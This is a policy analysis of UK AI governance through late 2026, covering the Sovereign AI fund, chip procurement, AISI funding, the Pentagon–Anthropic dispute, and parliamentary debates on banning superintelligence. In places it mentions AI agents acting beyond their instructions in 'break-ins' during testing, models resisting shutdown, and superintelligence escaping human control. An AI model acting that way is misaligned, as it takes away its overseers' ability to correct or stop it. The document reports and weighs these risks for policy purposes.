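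Kendall did not expect to catch up. As technology secretary, she said Britain should not "try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

The Sovereign AI fund started work in April 2026. It offers start-ups £1 million to £10 million each and free use of public supercomputers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI fund promises fast-tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026). It's too early to judge the fund by its returns, which usually take years.

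### The commitment to buy British chips

Kendall (2025) announced the advance market commitment in November 2025, under which the government would spend up to £100 million on British AI hardware for public supercomputers once the products met a high performance benchmark. She admitted that this "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" elsewhere, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. The government later raised the sum to £150 million and planned to award the contracts in summer 2026.

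The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026) lists Fractile, OLIX and Lumai as the winners of the December awards. All three make chips or servers for inference (running a trained model). Lumai's processors calculate with light to save energy.

Some of these companies may not have needed the help. Fractile raised £165 million in May and then joined investors, including Sovereign AI, in a funding round worth over £500 million. That round valued the company at more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). A company with that much private money has largely crossed the valley of death. But investors had known about the commitment for a year, and the prospect of a government contract may have encouraged them.

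The public benefit could also go abroad. Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* notes that the hardware plan does not require the government to buy chips from British companies, and that foreign owners control several prominent British chip companies. The new supercomputer will have a general-purpose "spine" from an established supplier, according to DSIT's *AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*.

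### Spending on risk

| Spending | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | Testing frontier models, safety research and helping society withstand AI risks |
| AISI, 2026 Budget | £120 million | Further testing, research and technical standards |
| Alignment Project | £15 million at its launch in 2025 | Outside research on making AI do what people intend, with backing from companies and charities as well as governments |
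| Biosecurity, 2026 Budget | £165 million | A £100 million laboratory, and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| Cyber defence, 2026 Budget | £130 million | AI-powered defences and a centre for finding weaknesses in computer systems |

The 2026 items come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). They total £415 million of the £621 million that EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counted for all the AI measures. On Budget day, Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put the full package at more than £700 million.

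The Prime Minister's Office puts the Budget's spending on testing and protection at £500 million. The Treasury's list accounts for all but £85 million of this if the figure includes biosecurity, but only half if it doesn't.

Most of the Budget's security money addresses misuse. Better defences against hackers and engineered diseases would be valuable even if nobody built superintelligence, but they would not help people correct a system that had escaped their control. The £120 million for AISI is the item most relevant to that problem, though AISI also spends money on other risks.

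AISI's two allocations total £360 million, and public compute and Sovereign AI together get about seven times as much. This comparison slightly understates support for safety, because safety researchers can also use public compute, and Fractile's chief executive expects AISI to use the new hardware. Even so, AISI's funding over several years is far below the level Jones thinks the United States could easily justify, a third of 1% of one year's GDP, which would be about £10 billion for Britain.

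### Comparison with private investment

British AI start-ups raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025 and more than half that amount in the first three months of 2026, according to a government statement quoted by Computer Weekly (2026). Sovereign AI's original £500 million was about a twelfth of the 2025 total, and Fractile's latest funding round was as large. The government also counts £68 billion of investment pledged since January 2025, though companies can delay or cancel pledged projects such as data centres.

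The gap is wider at the frontier, where Anthropic spends almost $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. It spends more than the total of both AISI allocations in less than a week. Britain's present funding is too small to set the pace of frontier AI, whether the government adds money or withholds it. But the same money can make a larger difference in safety research, which attracts much less private funding than new products do.

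### Procurement as a safety lever

A large buyer can demand what voluntary agreements leave to a company's discretion. A contract could require a frontier developer to give AISI access before release, report serious incidents within a few days and keep records for inspectors. A supplier that broke these terms could lose the contract or have to pay damages, and none of this would require a new law.

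One country's government has limited power to impose conditions through procurement because it buys only a small share of what a frontier company sells. If Britain spent £100 million a year on Anthropic's models, that would pay for a little more than one day of the company's compute. The company could decline a costly condition, and British officials would then lose access to some of the best models.

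Ordinary procurement conditions also cover only the product on sale, not the models a company uses internally. A government could refuse to buy from any company that did not let outsiders examine those models too, but it would need a lot of buying power to get companies to accept such a broad condition. Several governments could combine their buying power by adopting the same terms. This would be easier than negotiating a treaty, and a company would find it harder to give up all of those customers than just one.

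Contract conditions that developers can easily meet are the most realistic. Reporting incidents promptly takes little effort, and California already requires it of the largest companies. A British contract could extend the duty to incidents that affect British public services, even if they happened elsewhere.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A buyer can also use its power to weaken a developer's limits on how its AI is used. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

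A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and in October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But in August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

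The Pentagon had a reasonable concern, since an army cannot depend on software that its supplier might restrict during a war. But the ability to influence a model after selling it also lets a developer correct dangerous behaviour. A safety-minded buyer would want the supplier to keep that ability, under agreed rules about when to use it.

Anthropic did not give way, and its spending on compute kept growing. If one of the world's richest buyers could not make the company drop its limits, Britain should not expect to impose new ones through its contracts. The dispute also gives other developers a reason not to ask for limits.

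### Dependence and conflicts of interest

Liz Kendall said in a speech that five companies control 70% of the world's AI compute, as reported in City AM's *Liz Kendall hails ‘Brit-maxxing’ as Labour bets £1.1bn on AI chip race*. A government that relies on a few suppliers may hesitate to regulate them. Ministers present the Sovereign AI fund as part of the solution. Lord Leong, speaking for the government in January, said its "sole purpose" was to secure Britain's ability to access, shape and, where necessary, control critical AI. When Earl Russell asked how ministers would maintain human control over autonomous systems, Leong cited the fund's £500 million as part of his answer.

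Shares in British start-ups cannot provide that kind of control. The largest investment in the fund's usual range, £10 million, would buy about 0.2% of Fractile and give the government no say over models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Public safety work also depends on these companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice what the government is spending on the laboratory. The credits could speed up valuable research. But the laboratory may build its methods around products it will later have to pay for, and ministers may be reluctant to offend donors whose models AISI tests.

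The state also has a conflict of interest. It owns shares in Fractile and OLIX and is now their customer, so it gains as an investor if it judges their chips generously. An independent test of whether the chips meet the benchmark would reduce this conflict.

Clifford chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. In 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the AI minister what checks the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether some conflicts were too serious for a chair to manage by stepping out of particular decisions.

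Onwurah did not accuse Clifford of misusing information, but her concern is understandable. ARIA backs the Scaling Inference Lab, where British companies test new AI hardware. The lab is partly meant to show that hardware to frontier developers, and Anthropic is one of the largest. Recusal could keep Clifford out of decisions on particular grants, but a chair also influences which fields the agency supports.

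### Whether buying AI brings superintelligence closer

Buying AI for public services probably has very little effect on when anyone builds superintelligence. A tool that analyses chest X-rays is narrow AI, and paying for it does little for frontier research. Subscriptions to general-purpose models help finance their successors, but British public spending on them is tiny compared with the developers' other income.

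The government's chip commitment may do more per pound to speed up superintelligence than its spending on AI for public services, although private investors are already putting far more into similar chips. Cheaper inference chips would lower the cost of running AI in hospitals, but also the cost of running thousands of agents that do AI research. They could also make reinforcement learning cheaper, since it relies heavily on inference. The government names frontier AI developers among the customers it hopes British chip companies will win.

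Public contracts could also make restraint harder. A department whose contract promised steady upgrades would have a reason to oppose a pause, even if the pause let it keep its existing models. Departments can avoid this by buying models that are already good enough for the job, on terms that guarantee security fixes but not a more capable successor.

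## How the United Kingdom has weighed the two approaches

British governments of both main parties have taken a pro-innovation approach to AI since 2023. Labour promised an exception for the most powerful models but had not introduced a law on them by early December 2026. Parliament has pressed ministers to regulate frontier AI or forbid superintelligence, and the prime minister has begun to warn of the danger himself.

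### From the white paper to Labour's promise

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to challenge decisions. A medical regulator would deal with AI that reads scans, and a financial regulator with AI that approves loans. The government created no new regulator and did not put the principles into law, because it thought early legislation could hold back innovation. No regulator was responsible for deciding which models a company could train.

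The House of Lords debated the risks of advanced AI on 24 July 2023. Viscount Camrose, replying for the government, defended the white paper and pointed to Britain's upcoming safety summit. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Leading companies also agreed to let governments test models before release.

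That agreement was voluntary, and MPs soon had doubts about it. Computer Weekly reported that the Commons science committee was worried by claims that AISI could not get access to some developers' models. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes the bill the new government was drafting to address the public-safety risks of frontier AI while supporting growth. No bill appeared, and in November 2025 a minister told the Lords that the government could not confirm the timing, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). The next month, LabourList's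 *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argued that Labour should keep its promise by making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator.

Ministers instead stayed close to the white paper. According to Hansard, Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in February 2026 that, for nearly all AI, regulators should focus on how people use it. Hansard also records that when peers asked about AI legislation in July, the government pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill".

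### The Lords debate on a moratorium

By January 2026 superintelligence was coming up in Parliament every few weeks. In December MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked in the Lords how the government would keep advanced AI controllable, citing a warning from the head of MI5 about autonomous systems that might "evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 26 January the government told peers that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

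Three days later Lord Hunt asked whether ministers planned to propose an international moratorium. Hansard records ten speeches before the minister's reply. Five speakers supported a moratorium or a prohibition: Hunt, Lord Strasburger, the Bishop of Hereford, Baroness Foster and Lord Clement-Jones. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but not achievable for now, and the other four were sceptical or opposed. Peers choose which debates to speak in, and the campaign group ControlAI had helped Hunt and Foster, so these numbers are weak evidence of opinion in the House as a whole.

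Hunt argued that companies were racing because each feared its competitors, so none would slow down alone. He said governments could break this pattern because no country, including the United States and China, had an interest in losing control of its infrastructure or weapons. He rejected the view that the times were too hostile for a treaty, pointing out that countries had agreed to nuclear disarmament during the Cold War and to ban chemical weapons in the 1990s.

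The point about shared interests is sound but incomplete, because a government that expects to keep control of its own system will not think the danger applies to it, and Hunt did not say how to persuade such a government. Also, the treaties he cited dealt with missiles and stockpiles that inspectors could count. The Cold War agreement he seems to have meant, on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating.

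Hunt also used Baroness Harding's argument about the Warnock committee, which proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research long before scientists could keep embryos alive in the lab for 14 days. Harding thought the rule had settled public concerns and given Britain a competitive advantage in fertility research, and Hunt expected a similar benefit from leading on AI. But Britain adopted the rule without waiting for a treaty, so the example is better support for a British licensing law than for an international moratorium.

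### Whether regulating use is enough

Clement-Jones made the most direct attack on the government's approach of regulating how people use AI but not how they develop it. He argued that regulators cannot manage a system that surpasses human intelligence in every field sector by sector, because people will already have lost the ability to control it.

This overstates what would happen, because developers might be able to control a superintelligence if they solved the control problem before building it. But his conclusion does not depend on the overstatement. Sector regulators have a role when a hospital or bank uses a model. A developer that privately uses a model to build its successor is not providing healthcare or lending money, so no sector regulator is clearly responsible. The break-ins later that year supported his argument, since the agents were being tested and no customer had deployed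 them.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, said existing regulators were best placed to understand the risks in their own sectors. She mentioned guidance from the data protection regulator, a strategy from the communications regulator Ofcom, and a review by the financial regulator. These are reasonable answers about everyday AI. For frontier models, she cited the work of AISI, which had tested more than 30 of them and passed its findings to the developers. But Clement-Jones had pointed out that AISI's powers were only advisory, and she did not say what would happen if a company ignored its advice.

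### Enforcement and the danger of stopping alone

Lord Tarassenko said a moratorium would be unenforceable, and Lord Patel said moratoriums would not work. Neither explained why in the four minutes each had. Strasburger admitted that enforcement would be even harder than agreement, but said there was no choice. Having no choice is a reason to try, but it does not show that trying would succeed. Foster called for "verifiable commitments" from all the major AI-developing countries without describing how to verify them. Nobody discussed monitoring chips, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published a detailed plan for doing so two months earlier.

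Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as proof that countries can agree quickly about a universal threat. He said every country had signed it within two years. It actually took 22 years for every country to join, though the treaty was working well before then.

The sceptics still wanted more than the government was offering. Tarassenko asked for a consultation on regulating AGI, including whether to give AISI legal powers to test companies' models. He also supported Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. Patel wanted Britain to work with countries that had begun to regulate, such as South Korea and Australia. Neville-Jones wanted companies to report what they were building and submit to audits. Lord Stevenson opposed suppressing superintelligence but doubted that Ofcom could cope with it, because its codes of conduct take too long to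 develop and often face legal challenges.

Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10%. He was more afraid that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first while a "one-sided moratorium" held the West back. He said nuclear weapons have spread even though they need huge facilities that other countries can see, and he thought superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide.

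Hunt had asked about an international moratorium, and nobody in the debate argued that Britain should halt alone. Markham's point about hiding does apply to a joint halt, but he exaggerated it. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, which a terrorist group could not easily buy or power in secret. If superintelligence did become easy enough for such a group to build, a Western lead would not stop al-Qaeda from building it a little later, unless whoever built it first used it to stop everyone else. Markham's better suggestion was to research "kill switches" for shutting systems down and offer any that worked to the whole world, because every developer has a reason to want one.

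### Whether leading in AI keeps Britain safest

Lloyd never said whether the government would seek a moratorium. She ended by arguing for the opposite course, saying that Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all". She said that resilience depends on being competitive and that it matters who builds and influences the models.

Part of this argument is persuasive. A country with its own AI industry is less exposed if a foreign supplier cuts it off. It can also hire experts who know how frontier models work, and AISI's reputation depends on such people.

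But Britain does not lead in building frontier models. Even with more investment, strong British companies would not protect the country if a superintelligence escaped control in California or Shanghai, and if it escaped in London, British success would have caused the disaster. Lloyd's examples were AI growth zones, computing skills and help for start-ups, all of which could continue under a ban on superintelligence.

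| Argument | Reply in the debate | Still unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt: countries share an interest in a moratorium | Lloyd described Britain's existing international work | Whether the government would seek one |
| Clement-Jones: regulating use cannot control superintelligence | Sector regulators know their fields, and AISI tests models | Who could stop a dangerous model before anyone deployed it |
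| Tarassenko: a moratorium is unenforceable | Strasburger said there was no choice | How inspectors would check compliance |
| Tarassenko: consult on AGI and on powers for AISI | Lloyd would not speculate about legislation | Whether and when a consultation would start |
| Markham: stopping alone helps worse actors | Nobody had proposed stopping alone | How far secret projects threaten a joint halt |
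| Foster: treat extinction as a national security priority | AISI shares evidence of the most serious risks with security bodies | Whether the government accepts extinction as a priority |

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 September the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan, now minister for AI, whether the government still thought voluntary commitments from frontier companies were sufficient. It also asked what the companies had to report after an incident like the break-in.

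Four days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to Burnham asking him to support it. They also wanted him to use Britain's G20 presidency to build a "coalition of the willing" for an international agreement.

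The letter showed that the idea had support across parties and beyond a few enthusiasts. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians signed it, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, who once led the civil service. But the signatories were only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. The government said the bill was not the right approach.

Without government support, a bill like Sobel's has almost no chance of becoming law. It competes with other backbench bills for time on a few Fridays a year, and if time runs out, a single MP can block it by objecting. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on Friday 13 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the main Commons chamber, so MPs evidently did not debate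 Sobel's bill on the 13th.

Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led that debate. He planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence", while accepting that AI could help the economy, public services and science. As a backbench debate, it could put pressure on ministers but not change the law.

### The government's response in the autumn

Ministers rejected Sobel's bill but did not rule out legislation. In a letter to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

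In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 12 October that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks from their own products. He announced better cyber defences for government and a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He also said ministers would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could protect essential services.

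This was a change from January, when Lloyd had spoken mainly about research and testing. The government was now preparing for AI systems that act beyond their instructions. But an emergency team helps only if people can still contain the system when the team arrives, and none of these measures limits what a company may train.

### The human rights committee's case for a law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights also reached part of Clement-Jones's conclusion, by examining more ordinary harms. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), covers discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy when AI harms them. Sobel chairs the committee, which published the report six days after he introduced his bill, but its members come from both Houses and include Conservatives and Liberal Democrats.

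The committee found problems at every stage, from the design of a system to oversight after its release. It can be hard to tell what caused a violation, and the law is unclear on who is liable. Suppose an employer's AI unfairly rejects job applicants because of how another company trained the underlying model. A rule that covers only the employer puts the duty on a business that may be unable to find or fix the fault.

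The committee made 20 recommendations. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the recommendations include due diligence duties for developers and for organisations that use AI, and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) adds that the committee wants an oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain.

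These proposals would give Britain a regulator that could inspect AI companies, and a law on superintelligence would need such a regulator too. But checking for discrimination is very different from testing whether a model would resist being shut down, and a regulator with both jobs might spend most of its time on discrimination. The government had two months to respond to the report. By the end of November it had still not introduced a general AI bill.

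### "Guardrails for growth"

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its own inquiry on 13 October by hearing from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns. It then put their evidence straight to a second panel of representatives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, said companies should not be free to "unleash dangers they cannot control".

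Five weeks later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which identified ten gaps in British protection. Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's eleven seats, so the criticism came largely from the government's own party.

| Gap | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Nobody has set a level of danger at which the state must act |
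| Legal power to examine models | AISI depends on companies to give it access |
| Independent checks on safety claims | A developer has an interest in a favourable result |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | A model can cause harm before its release |
| Evidence of safety before release | Developers do not have to show that a model is safe |
| Compulsory incident reporting | A company can keep a failure quiet |
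| Power to restrict or halt deployment | The state may find a danger and be unable to act |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | A developer cannot recall a model once others have copied its weights |
| Liability and redress | Injured people may not know whom to sue |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees may be the first to see a problem |

The committee recommended ways to close every gap it listed, including a regulator with the power to stop models. It did not list the lack of a ban on superintelligence as a gap. Its recommendations combine the two approaches, since liability for damage fits a pro-innovation policy and requiring evidence of safety before release is precautionary.

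The gap around training and internal use matters most for superintelligence, because a company can use an unreleased model to design its successor. A power to stop would therefore have to cover training and internal use as well as release.

The committee also described five approaches that may all be necessary:

- specific laws against known risks;
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm;
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company violates;
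- criminal penalties for misusing models; and
- an international convention on AI safety.

It argues that each has limits on its own. Criminal penalties, for example, might deter a hacker but would do nothing about a misaligned system whose developer had tried to make it safe. Digital rights help a person challenge an unfair decision, but nobody could seek a remedy after human extinction. Only the duty to prevent harm, some of the specific laws and the convention could directly restrain the development of superintelligence.

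The committee also expects Britain to earn money by exporting AI assurance, the tests and checks that show customers whether a system is safe. This economic argument is more concrete than the committee's general claim that trust increases adoption, because companies would pay for a British service.

The committee acknowledges that any British law would be seriously limited because most developers of advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China. A British regulator could block a model from the British market and stop work in British laboratories, including Google DeepMind's, but it could not prevent an American company from training a superintelligence in the United States and keeping it for internal use.

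### Whether AISI should have legal powers

Under voluntary arrangements with developers, AISI has tested dozens of models, sometimes before release, and developers have fixed weaknesses that it found. Companies may tell a research partner things they would hide from an enforcement agency, and talented researchers may prefer studying models to preparing prosecutions. The committee wants to protect both companies' cooperation and AISI's ability to recruit.

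But a voluntary system is least reliable when the stakes are highest, because a company that found something alarming in its newest model would have the strongest reason to delay a test or restrict what AISI could see. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. Voluntary cooperation also gives the government no way to act if AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

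Making AISI the regulator, as the LabourList article proposed, would give legal powers to people who understand the models. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, and the government would struggle to recruit a second team of the same quality. The disadvantage is that AISI would have to judge companies whose voluntary help it still wanted for research.

In British aviation, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes, and a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates airlines. A similar arrangement for AI would leave AISI to test models and give a small regulator the power to demand access, require incident reports and order a company to stop. The regulator could use AISI's technical advice instead of duplicating its staff. The law would also have to guarantee AISI access to models, or the regulator would have to rely on whatever evidence companies chose to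 provide.

### Burnham's warning

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, which consists of Commons committee chairs, that Britain needed "a new conversation about AI". He had received a letter from AISI's directors the day before. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham quotes their main conclusion, a tentative warning that AI could outpace human oversight.

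De Zoete and Burnikell also write in the letter, according to The Straits Times, that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This matters more to the dispute about precaution because it is close to the premise that nobody can yet show that they would control a superintelligence, and it comes from the government's own experts.

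Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase could come from better detection or greater willingness to report. Even if all of it is real, the increase is evidence of misuse by people, and at most weak evidence about whether an AI system would escape human control.

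He concluded that humans must always remain in control of AI, and proposed four guardrails to support that principle. He did not call for a pause, and said he did not want to alarm anyone. He described AI as a force for good that could improve health research and productivity within a decade. The Prime Minister's Office announced that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI to unlock its opportunities and manage its dangers.

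Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the guardrails, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry were worried and thought intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but it doesn't resolve Byrne's concern, because a company that wants rules may still want to decide what outsiders can publish about it.

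### International agreement before a domestic law

Burnham's government has put an international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law. He told the committee that governments would have to make the decisive choices while Britain was becoming convener of the G20. Common guardrails would also mean everyone was "talking the same language". Another reason to look abroad first is where developers are based, since only an agreement that includes the United States and China could cover most frontier models.

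Following this order takes time. The G20 leaders will not meet under Britain's presidency until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until then. An agreement might come later still or be too vague to enforce. If Britain has passed no law by then, AISI will have relied on voluntary access throughout a year in which its own directors think AI could outpace human control.

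Britain also does not have to choose. Ministers are already taking the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill through Parliament without waiting for other countries. It will require providers of essential services, including data centres, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Those rules are designed for attacks on infrastructure, so they are a poor substitute for requiring AI developers to report when a model ignores its instructions during training.

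A domestic law could also make Britain more convincing abroad. Burnham wants independent experts to check developers everywhere, but Britain does not yet give its own experts a legal right to do so. Other countries copied Britain's AISI before there was any treaty.

The best argument for delay is that Britain might write detailed rules that soon conflict with an international standard. Legislating now might also irritate the Trump administration, whose agreement Burnham needs, or lead a company to withhold a model from British testers and customers. These are stronger objections to a comprehensive AI bill than to a short one. A short bill could give AISI a right of access, require prompt incident reports, create an emergency power to stop a dangerous model, and let ministers update the technical details as countries agree on them.
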